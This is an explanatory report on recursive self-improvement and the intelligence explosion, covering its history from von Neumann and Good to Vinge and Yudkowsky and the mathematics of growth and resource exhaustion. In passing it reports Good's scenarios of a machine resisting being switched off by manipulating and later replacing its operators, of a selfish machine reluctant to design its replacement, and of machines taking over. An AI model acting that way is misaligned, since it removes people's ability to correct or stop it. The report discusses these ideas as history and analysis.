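# Recursive Self-Improvement and the Intelligence Explosion: Critical Points and the Assumptions Behind Them

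## What the claim says, and two meanings of a critical point

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence driven by machines that design better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. It rests on a loop called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. If designing AI systems takes intelligence, a more intelligent system can design a better successor, and that successor can do the same. The take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether that takes weeks or decades.

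One version of the idea adds the claim that intelligences that perfect or copy themselves use energy, materials and data ever faster. As the remaining supply shrinks, the amount used in one unit of time eventually equals everything that is left. In this version, that moment is the "critical point".

Self-improvement is different from self-replication. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which lists terms used since Good with their dates, quotes the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek on the difference. Machines that fully automate production can self-replicate, and machines that automate research can self-improve. Trammell and Korinek expected automated production to raise economic growth dramatically even on its own, while automated research would speed up that change but might not cause it alone. Each copy of an AI system also needs its own chips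 and electricity, whereas a better algorithm may do the same work on fewer chips. Anyone who says that self-improvement increases resource consumption is assuming that the savings are used to do more work.

### Where growth starts and where it runs out

"Critical" has a settled meaning in nuclear engineering, and a reactor engineer who heard the resource claim would probably misunderstand it. According to the *Criticality* entry in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary, a reactor is critical when each fission releases enough neutrons to sustain an ongoing series of reactions. A reactor reaches this state as it starts to work, long before its fuel runs out, and stays critical throughout normal operation.

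So "critical point" can refer to two different conditions. The onset threshold is the condition under which each improvement causes enough further improvement to keep the process growing, and any explosion would begin there. The exhaustion point is the moment, near the end of the process, when consumption per unit of time equals the remaining resources. This report uses separate names for them because evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

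A process can reach the exhaustion point without crossing the onset threshold, or cross the threshold long before exhaustion. Suppose a company digs 100 tonnes of ore every year from a mine that holds 1,000. After nine years 100 tonnes remain, enough for one more year, so the mine has reached the exhaustion point without any growth in digging. Now suppose the company digs 1 tonne in the first year and doubles the amount every year, in a mine that holds 1,023 tonnes. After nine years it has dug 511 tonnes, and the remaining 512 are exactly what it will dig in the tenth. Half the ore was still in the ground a year before the end, and three-quarters of it two years before, so growth removes most of the warning. These fractions depend on the growth rate, the size of the stock and the unit of time. A newly started reactor, by contrast, has crossed the onset threshold but still has almost all its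 fuel.

The next sections cover, in order, the history of the idea, the arithmetic of the exhaustion point, the arguments over whether AI could cross the onset threshold, and the mathematical models of that crossing. Later sections cover observations: historical statistics, experiments on AI systems doing AI research, reports from laboratories and experts, and measurements of the chips, electricity and data that AI uses.

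### The multiplication factor

Engineers describe the onset of a chain reaction with the multiplication factor k, the average number of new events that each event causes. In a reactor, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons. Some of these split other atoms, while others leak out of the core or end up in material that does not split. Training material from the International Atomic Energy Agency defines k as the number of neutrons produced by one generation divided by the number that generation loses to absorption and leakage. When k is exactly 1, every generation is as large as the one before.

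Starting from 100 events, small differences in k work out like this:

| Round | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 81 | 100 | 121 |
| 5 | 59 | 100 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |

Suppose two chains each start with 100 events, and the number of events is multiplied each round by 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other. After one round they differ little. After ten rounds, the stronger chain produces more than seven times as many events per round as the weaker one. After fifty, the weaker chain has almost stopped, while the stronger one produces about 11,700 events a round.

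A chain can produce many events before it dies out. At k = 0.9, the first 100 events and all their descendants add up to 1,000. In AI, this would mean that each improvement speeds up research just enough to yield nine-tenths of another improvement. Such a loop would never take off, but it would multiply the initial progress by ten. A laboratory could therefore get a large speed-up from using AI to build AI and still be below the onset threshold.

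The factor k also doesn't specify how long a round takes, which is called the generation time. At k = 1.1, the number of events doubles in a little over seven rounds. According to the IAEA, a neutron's average life may be as short as one ten-millionth of a second, so seven rounds could pass in less than a millionth of a second. If a round of the improvement loop is the development of a new AI model and takes six months, the same k means a doubling in about three and a half years.

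### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time is constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training speed therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or once every nine months if the pace was even.

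In hyperbolic growth, the doubling times shrink so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes eight years, the next four, then two, then one, and so on. The total time never passes sixteen years, however many doublings follow. The table compares this case with a line and an exponential that start at the same value and also reach 200 in year 8.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
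|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 12 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 14 | 275 | 336 | 800 |
| 15 | 288 | 367 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 300 | 400 | no finite value |

An observer who had only the measurements from years 0 and 8 could not tell the three apart.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term "singular growth" for any growth, hyperbolic or not, that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Some growth is faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Modellers who use singular growth curves typically expect them to fit for a while, perhaps over a very large range of capability, and then stop fitting.

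Explosive growth usually follows an S-curve. It looks exponential or hyperbolic until some limit makes it flatten out. The onset threshold lies at the foot of the curve. A resource shortage can cause the flattening at the top, but Ord lists several other possible causes, including the limits of a given kind of chip, of a given kind of algorithm, and of intelligence itself. An explosion could level off for one of those reasons long before it reached any exhaustion point.

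The comparison with neutrons is loose, because a neutron is gone once an atom absorbs it, while a better algorithm stays available for later work to build on. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look at how a technology's percentage growth rate changes as the technology improves, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. If the growth rate falls, progress continues but fizzles out. If it stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises, they call this self-sustaining acceleration. This test is stricter than the reactor engineer's, since a chain reaction with a steady k of 1.1 grows exponentially and counts as well past critical, but exponential growth is only the boundary case in the economists' scheme.

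### Stocks and flows

The resource claim refers to "the resources that remain", a phrase that fits stocks much better than flows. A stock is a fixed amount that use depletes, like ore in a mine. A flow arrives at a certain rate, like electricity from a grid, and using it today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. Growing demand eventually exhausts a stock, whereas consumption of a flow can rise only to the rate at which it arrives and can stay there for as long as the flow lasts.

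Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, call these a tank and a flow, and work out both cases for energy. A tank runs dry when total use since the start equals its original contents, and a flow reaches its limit when a year's demand equals a year's supply. The world now uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), and the Earth receives about 5.5 million exajoules a year from sunlight. If demand grew at 15 per cent a year, it would match that sunlight in roughly 60 years. The largest tank they consider is the deuterium in the oceans, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. It holds nearly three million times the energy of a year's sunlight and would last about 147 years at the same growth rate.

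This calculation deserves little weight as a forecast because it applies a 15 per cent growth rate to all energy use from the first year. That is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand alone, and AI used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. The arithmetic is sound, though, and it shows that under steady exponential growth, even an enormously larger supply adds only a modest amount of time.

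AI draws on both stocks and flows. Electricity is a flow. The text that people have written and that AI developers can obtain is close to a stock. Training a model on a book does not destroy the book, but developers can run out of unused text to add, and Nachtrieb and Smith cite an estimate that this could happen by 2032. Chips are a stock of machines that deliver a flow of computation. The computing power used to train, test and run AI systems is usually called compute. Knowledge is a stock that research adds to. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, each year's new algorithms raise the level reached in earlier years.

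### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In a research note, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, observes that everyone takes recursive self-improvement (RSI) to mean feedback from what models can do to how fast models improve. Writers disagree about how much feedback is needed. Some count any feedback. Others keep the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that needs no people at all.

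*When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, belongs to the last group. It defines RSI as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the piece, has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version. Cunningham quotes Clark as also describing a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI laboratories speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Ord uses the term most broadly, for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the loop fizzles out or explodes.

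In the broad sense, which is more useful here, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, which then do the same, though humans may still do part of the work. Anthropic describes one such future, in which AI systems carry out much of the development while people continue to set research directions and judge results. A definition that required full automation would exclude that case and suggest that full automation and take-off are the same event. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two because a fully automated process can still slow down if new ideas become harder to find.

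Under the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way. Ord's early examples include an AI system that in 2022 found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of what a neural network does when it runs. It is much harder to determine how strong this loop is, and whether it is getting stronger, than to show that it exists.

Intelligence has no agreed unit of measurement. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an explosion of intelligence proper, and argues that one must settle what intelligence is before asking whether anyone would notice it exploding. Many recent models avoid the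 problem by tracking how efficiently AI systems use compute, which researchers can count. Ord calls what these models describe an "efficiency explosion".

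## Where the idea came from

People worried that machines would overtake them long before anyone explained how machines could make that happen themselves. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler warned that people were creating their own successors and would in time become the inferior race. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins a timeline of such arguments with Butler's essay, in which only people improve the machines. An intelligence explosion also needs machines that produce better machines, and the first scientist in the timeline to discuss those is the mathematician John von Neumann, in 1948.

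### A critical size for machines and for minds

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book based partly on lectures he gave in December 1949, von Neumann starts from two observations that seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and one would expect the same of any machine that builds another, because it must contain a complete description of the other machine as well as rules for building it. But living things make copies of themselves, and simple organisms have evolved into much more complex ones.

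Von Neumann resolved the contradiction with a threshold. He used "complication" to mean how difficult and involved the things an object can do are. Below a certain minimum, machines can build only machines less complicated than themselves, which build even simpler ones. Above it, a machine can build others that are as complicated as itself or more so. He called this minimum a "critical size" and thought that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the minimum, measured simply by counting parts, was in the millions for machines made from one or two dozen simple kinds of part. He had no good estimate, and he admitted that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it.

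Muehlhauser thinks von Neumann came very close to stating the idea of an intelligence explosion. That is fair with regard to the threshold, since a machine that can do more may also be able to build more. But von Neumann said nothing about how fast the process would run, and he was trying to explain evolution. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, says he considered self-copying alone trivial, because crystals do it. He wanted to find the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection becomes possible. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, he hoped for machines that could both reproduce and do useful work that could become more complex as the machines evolved. That kind of evolution needs no designer, whereas in an intelligence explosion machines get better because earlier machines understand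 how to improve them.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to nuclear reactors. He was answering an objection that Ada Lovelace had raised in the nineteenth century, when she wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing imagined someone putting an idea into a machine and getting a brief response, like the note from a piano string struck by a hammer. He then compared the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor). In a pile below critical size, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile, the disturbance will very likely keep growing until it destroys the pile.

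Turing thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a fairly small proportion were "supercritical", meaning that one idea may lead them to a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

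Turing was describing the multiplication factor k, with ideas in place of neutrons and the threshold at 1. His chain-reaction analogy predates Good's paper by at least fifteen years, and it concerns how the reaction starts. The pile in his example is destroyed, but it doesn't run out of fuel. His question was also narrower than the later one. A supercritical person has many ideas without necessarily becoming more intelligent, and nothing in the passage involves a mind that designs a better mind. Turing didn't offer the comparison as evidence, and described it and another analogy as "recitations tending to produce belief".

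The same paper does describe a loop for improving machines, but a person runs it. Turing suggested building a simple "child machine", teaching it, then building another and seeing whether it learned better or worse. The experimenter would take the place of natural selection and should work faster, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would help. Turing gave the machine a small part in its own improvement, since it might work out some of its own rules for reasoning, including rules about which methods to prefer.

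Turing made a bolder claim in a 1951 text that Muehlhauser quotes. He thought it probable that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage we should expect the machines to take control. Unlike the comparison with the pile, this is a claim about speed. According to Muehlhauser's summary, Turing based his conclusion on ways computers might learn, and it did not depend on their designing their successors.

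### Good's argument

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. There they talked about intelligent machines and automatic chess players, according to James Barrat in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 report in which Good describes a machine designing an even better machine and writes that "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". The report predates the 1962 talks by Good in which Barrat says the idea of an intelligence explosion was born.

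Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes more fully how the process would start. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could then probably build one with the intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At this stage, Good wrote, there would "unquestionably" be an explosive development in science.

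Good explained in a note that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a comparison with the past, so scientific progress could meet it by jumping to a much higher steady rate, without growing hyperbolically or even exponentially.

The 1962 chapter is also more cautious than the paper that made the idea famous. Good considered the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence, in which case the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. In another note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can be too large. He preferred other explanations of why people aren't more intelligent, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy. The volume also contains an early version of the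 worry that research problems could slow an intelligence explosion. An editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make much progress on them.

Good also raised the problem that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

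Most later writers start from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished revising it in May 1964, according to a note of his that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. It sets out a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, because Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits. The argument for the explosion takes up one short passage. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

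1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

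The first two steps are a definition and an observation that follows from it. They don't show that anyone can build such a machine, which Good argued for separately. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of design ability, and the first machine scores 110. It designs a machine 5 per cent better than itself, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but none scores above about 121. To get an explosion, Good also needed the gains not to shrink too fast, which amounts to assuming that the process is above the onset threshold. He wrote "unquestionably" instead of arguing for this assumption, and much of the later criticism, covered in a later section, is about whether anyone can supply an argument for it.

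Good gave a reason for thinking that the first ultraintelligent machine was within reach. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence at double the cost, and he accused Bowden of overlooking the intelligence explosion. Even if Good was right about the cost, his argument covers only how to reach the first ultraintelligent machine and leaves open how much better the next one would be.

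### The condition about control, and Good's later views

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition at the end. Barrat complains about this, and the organism.earth collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the quotation with a full stop just before it. The omission makes Good sound more optimistic than he was, because he expected that the machine would have to tell people how to control it. The condition also applies only to the last step of the argument, so a machine that isn't docile could still set off an explosion.

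Good had raised this concern before 1965, writing in the 1959 report that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser quotes Good's reply, in the same article, to people who planned simply to switch off the power: the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

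His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The 1965 paper calls it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he still expected one within a few decades. These misses count against his judgement of how hard the first machine would be to build, but they are weak evidence about what would happen after that, because nobody had built one.

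After Good died, Barrat visited Good's former colleagues at Virginia Tech. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for decades, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later found a document that showed how. It was a short biography of himself, in the third person, that Good wrote for an award the IEEE Computer Society gave him in 1998. His 1965 paper had opened with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In the biography, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

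So Good changed his mind about the outcome, but in the lines Barrat quotes he gives no sign of having stopped believing in the explosion itself. A machine takeover would also make little sense without very capable machines.

### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He writes that this progress seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero.

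Histories of the idea now commonly start with this sentence, but people often read too much into it. Ulam was recalling a conversation, in a piece published after von Neumann's death, and he does not present the sentence as von Neumann's exact words. It doesn't mention intelligent machines or a feedback loop. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a formula with a singularity in the literal sense, since it reached infinity at a finite date, but it described human population growth.

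The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a 1983 column in *Omni*. He used it for the point at which people create intelligences greater than their own, after which the future becomes impossible to foresee. Two years later, Ray Solomonoff wrote equations for a feedback loop of this kind. Vinge expanded on his idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He quotes Ulam's sentence but says that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential.

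Vinge made several additions to Good's argument, including one about speed. He expected superhuman intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", and compared this to the step from natural selection to human thought. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought machines that could run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change just as large.

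Vinge called the result an "exponential runaway", but if each generation improves by the same factor and arrives sooner than the one before, growth is faster than exponential. His prediction was mainly about how much people could foresee, and he didn't base it on a growth formula. He argued that our models would stop applying once superhuman minds drove events. The models could stop applying even if every measurable quantity stayed finite.

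Vinge also made a distinction that Good's argument lacks, between two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks like a person but much faster, while a strongly superhuman one would be better in some way that speed alone does not provide. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thought.

Vinge thought the first superhuman intelligence could be a computer, but it could also be a large network together with its users, a person very closely connected to a machine, or a biologically enhanced human. He suspected that enhancing people would be much easier than building an artificial intelligence, because people already have working minds. On this view, the loop could start without the kind of artificial intelligence Good described, and people could remain part of it.

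He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, and reported that experts at a 1992 workshop had disagreed enormously about how much hardware it would take to match a brain. Most thought that computers would get there in ten to forty years, but some thought that machines might be short by a factor of ten billion.

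Vinge took seriously the possibility that there would be no singularity. In that case, he expected hardware improvements to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain them. The world would have some very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. This is one of the clearest early descriptions of a process that stays below the onset threshold. Progress stalls because machines don't help enough with design, rather than because materials or energy run out.

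Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool. He also thought laws against building it would fail, because the economic and military advantages were so great that someone else would build it. Good gave a similar reason for his own pessimism five years later.

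### Seed AI

Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than anyone at every intellectual task. Around 2001 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began writing about a less capable starting point, which he called a "seed AI". A seed AI is designed to understand its own workings, change them, and use the improved version to make further changes. At the start it has to be good enough at improving itself, but it does not have to be ultraintelligent.

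The change moves the onset threshold. A machine that was good at programming AI systems could cross it even if it were hopeless at poetry or politics. It could also stay below the threshold while beating people at many other tasks. Yudkowsky made "recursive self-improvement" central to the discussion, emphasizing that the system improves the same abilities it uses to make improvements. Good had suggested in 1962 that a machine might improve itself, but to get around its reluctance to design a replacement.

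A seed AI rewrites itself, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine designs another machine. Much of the present debate concerns something closer to Good's version, in which one generation of AI systems helps people develop the next. Yudkowsky returned to Good in a 2013 paper that opens with the 1965 passage and treats the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence. One section covers the minimal conditions for starting an explosion, so the emphasis is again on onset.

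### No early source for the resource claim

In the passages described above, "critical" and similar terms refer to onset, as with von Neumann's critical size, Turing's atomic pile, and Vinge's passing comparison of the approach of the singularity to air flow accelerating through a "critical speed". None of the passages describes an intelligence explosion as becoming critical when consumption per unit of time equals the resources that remain.

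Von Neumann's machines float in a container with a "practically unlimited supply" of parts, which they pick up and put together. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures, says that von Neumann intended to leave fuel and energy out of his first design and add them later, perhaps by including a battery among the parts. These simplifications were reasonable for someone who wanted to know whether a machine could build a more complex one, but they also mean that his "explosive" process never runs out of parts or energy.

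Von Neumann did write about a finite world in *Can we survive technology*, a 1955 Fortune article in which he argued that technological progress had begun to outgrow the Earth. He thought the world was running out of the geographical and political room that had let the industrial revolution keep spreading over larger areas. He said explicitly that the limit was not on technological progress as such, and the passage is not about machines that improve or copy themselves.

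Good worried that the population would grow once his machines had eliminated disease. This is a kind of resource problem, but people would cause it. He expected the machines themselves to design more economical successors.

The origin of the resource claim is therefore unclear. It may combine the old vocabulary of critical size with the separate idea that growth in a finite world must end, but no known text combines the two in this way.

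## When consumption catches up with what remains

The resource claim has no clear author, but it is specific enough to work out from just the size of the stock, the starting rate of use and the rate at which use grows.

### Deriving the exhaustion point

Call the stock at the start R, the amount used per day at the start c, and the growth rate of consumption g. After t days of exponential growth, consumption runs at c × e^(gt) units a day, where e is about 2.718, the base of the natural logarithm (ln). Adding up consumption from the start to day t, which means taking an integral, gives the total used so far:

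(c/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The stock runs out on the day T when this total equals R. Multiplying both sides by g/c and adding 1 turns the condition into e^(gT) = 1 + gR/c. Taking logarithms gives

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gR/c)

The exhaustion point comes somewhat earlier. On day t, the remaining stock is whatever the process will use between t and T, which is (c/g) × (e^(gT) − e^(gt)). Now choose a unit of time u, such as a day or a week. At the rate of day t, a period of that length uses u × c × e^(gt). Setting the two amounts equal and multiplying by g/c gives

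gu × e^(gt) = e^(gT) − e^(gt)

So e^(gT) is (1 + gu) times e^(gt), and the exhaustion point falls at

t = T − (1/g) × ln(1 + gu)

This formula assumes that the current rate holds for the whole period u. If we instead compare the remainder with what the coming period will actually use, as in the example of the doubling mine, the exhaustion point always comes exactly one unit of time before the end, whatever consumption did earlier. The claim is then true of anything that runs out, but only trivially, because a stock with one day's supply left runs out in one day.

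### A stock of a million units

Suppose the stock is a million units and consumption starts at one unit a day and doubles every day. The growth rate g is then ln 2, or about 0.693 a day, and the first formula gives a lifetime of about 19.4 days. The exhaustion point depends on the unit of time:

| Unit of time | Exhaustion point | Stock left at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | Day 19.4 | 3% |
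| Day | Day 18.6 | 41% |
| Week | Day 16.9 | 83% |
| Year | Day 11.4 | 99.6% |

All four rows describe the same process, and nothing special happens to it on any of these days. Someone who measures consumption by the hour gets about an hour's warning, while someone who measures it by the year would call the situation critical when almost none of the resource has been used. The resource claim is therefore incomplete without a stated unit of time.

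One unit of time does come from the process itself: 1/g, the time in which consumption grows by a factor of e, about 1.44 days in this example. With u = 1/g, ln(1 + gu) becomes ln 2, so the exhaustion point comes exactly one doubling time before the end. About half the stock is then left, if initial consumption was small compared with the stock. This is the most defensible version of the claim, and it amounts to the familiar fact that the last doubling uses as much as all the earlier ones together.

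Mining and oil companies often divide their reserves by current annual production to get the number of years left. The exhaustion point is when this ratio falls to one unit of time. If consumption grows, the ratio overstates how long the stock will last. On the first day of the example, the ratio is a million days, or more than 2,700 years, but the stock lasts less than three weeks.

A stock a thousand times larger would last only about ten days longer, because ten doublings multiply consumption by roughly a thousand. Slower growth helps far more. If consumption doubled every two days instead of every day, the original million units would last almost 37 days. In estimating when a real resource will run out, an error in the growth rate therefore matters much more than an error in the size of the stock, and the growth rate is also the most likely to change along the way.

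If consumption doesn't grow, the lifetime is R/c, and the exhaustion point still arrives, as it did in the mine with constant digging. An observer would therefore need to know how consumption had changed beforehand to tell whether an explosion took place, and even rapid growth in consumption would not show that the consumers had become more intelligent.

### Consumption that heads for infinity

Some models of take-off have hyperbolic growth. If consumption follows the same pattern, it runs at a/(s − t), where s is the date at which the formula reaches infinity and a sets the scale. Total use by day t is then a × ln(s/(s − t)). This total also grows without limit as t approaches s, so it must pass any finite R before then. Solving for the date gives

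T = s × (1 − e^(−R/a))

which is always earlier than s. Since the stock runs out first, consumption can never follow the formula all the way to the infinite value.

That result is correct but weaker than it sounds. Suppose consumption starts at one unit a day and the formula reaches infinity at the end of day 20, so that a is 20. A stock of 100 units runs out about three hours before then, a stock of 200 runs out 78 seconds before, and a stock of 300 runs out half a second before. A stock of a million units would run out so close to the end of day 20 that the remaining interval would have no physical meaning. Long before that, the process would need to extract and use material impossibly fast, so a limit on the rate of use would stop it while the stock was still nearly full.

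Whether singular growth exhausts a large stock also depends on the shape of the curve. If consumption started at the same one unit a day and rose with the inverse square of the time left, it would empty the million-unit stock about 35 seconds before the infinite date. If it rose with the inverse square root instead, it would use only 40 units in total, even though the rate of use would still go to infinity.

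### Four assumptions

The exponential formula assumes that nothing refills the stock, that used material is never recovered, that each task always needs the same amount, and that nobody cuts back. Adding an inflow makes little difference if consumption keeps growing. In the million-unit example, an inflow of 1,000 units a day would delay the end by only about 40 minutes. But if consumption levelled off below 1,000 units a day, the same inflow would keep the stock from ever running out.

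Recycling has a similarly small effect unless it is complete. If 90 per cent of everything used came back at once, the stock would in effect be ten times larger and last a little over three days longer. At 99.9 per cent, it would be a thousand times larger and last ten days longer. Recycling also uses energy. Pueyo (2018) points out in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* that energy can be used to recover even minerals dispersed in the environment. He expects extremely advanced technology to turn the separate limits on different materials into a single limit on energy. Fusion or solar power from space could raise that limit, but all the energy used would end up as heat and warm the planet.

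If he is right, the binding limit on very advanced machines would be how fast the Earth can get rid of heat. That is a limit on a flow, so the exhaustion point would not describe what stopped them.

Rising efficiency can make the stock last much longer. If work grows at rate g while the resources needed for each task fall at rate h, consumption grows at rate g − h. When the two rates are equal, consumption stays constant, and the stock in the example lasts a million days even though the machines do twice as much work every day. When h is larger, consumption shrinks, and a large enough stock never runs out. Physical limits would eventually stop these efficiency gains, but an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms could progress far before then.

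The savings may not last, because people often use more of something once it becomes cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. Pueyo thinks the effect could be extreme in an economy where superintelligent firms compete to grow with few legal constraints. This is a thought experiment about a deliberately unrestrained economy, so it suggests why savings might disappear but not how much of them would. He says the number of intelligent machines could instead stop growing while their abilities continue to rise. He compares this to an ecosystem that has reached its environmental limits, where total growth levels off but species better at processing information often replace the earlier ones.

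### Thinking for ever on a finite store

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether intelligent life could continue forever on a finite store of energy in an expanding, cooling universe. In his model, colder beings need less energy for each thought, but they also think more slowly. They cannot keep cooling indefinitely, because below a certain temperature they would produce waste heat faster than they could radiate it away. So Dyson had them hibernate for a growing share of the time while the heat escaped. With a suitable schedule, they could have an unlimited number of thoughts on a finite amount of energy. He estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need, in total, roughly the energy the Sun gives off in eight hours.

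In a simplified version, the beings use a fixed fraction of the remaining energy, say a tenth, in each cycle of activity and hibernation. From a store of 100 units they use 10, then 9, then 8.1, and after fifty cycles about half a unit is left. Over any number of further cycles they use less than what remains, so they never reach the exhaustion point. Projecting the current rate forward would wrongly predict an empty store in ten cycles, because consumption keeps falling.

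In Dyson's worked example, the rate of energy use falls in proportion to t^(−9/8), slightly faster than the age of the universe, t, rises. Total energy use after any time t is 8t times the rate at t. At the current rate, the remaining energy would therefore last eight times as long as the universe has already existed, and this margin grows as the universe ages.

The scheme probably fails in the real universe. The universe's expansion is accelerating, and if that continues, nothing can cool below a certain temperature without using energy. In Dyson's model, each thought then requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite store allows only a finite number of thoughts. The example still shows that intelligence with a finite supply does not logically have to reach an exhaustion point, because whether it does depends on how consumption changes over time.

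### Machines that consume the biosphere

The most detailed calculation for self-replicators concerns microscopic robots that turn living matter into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "grey goo". Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calls it ecophagy, the eating of an ecosystem. The robots would attack the biosphere first because they consist largely of carbon, which is about a thousand times more abundant in living matter than in ordinary rock, and because living matter also supplies energy. These robots don't exist, and in the calculation they don't get better at copying themselves, so the case tests the claim about replication separately from any growth in intelligence.

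Freitas estimates that the simplest such robot would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria. If heat is ignored, a population that starts with one robot would convert the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. Its mass would have to grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², which takes only 76 replication times because the growth is exponential. By the same arithmetic, a biosphere a thousand times larger would last only about 12 minutes longer.

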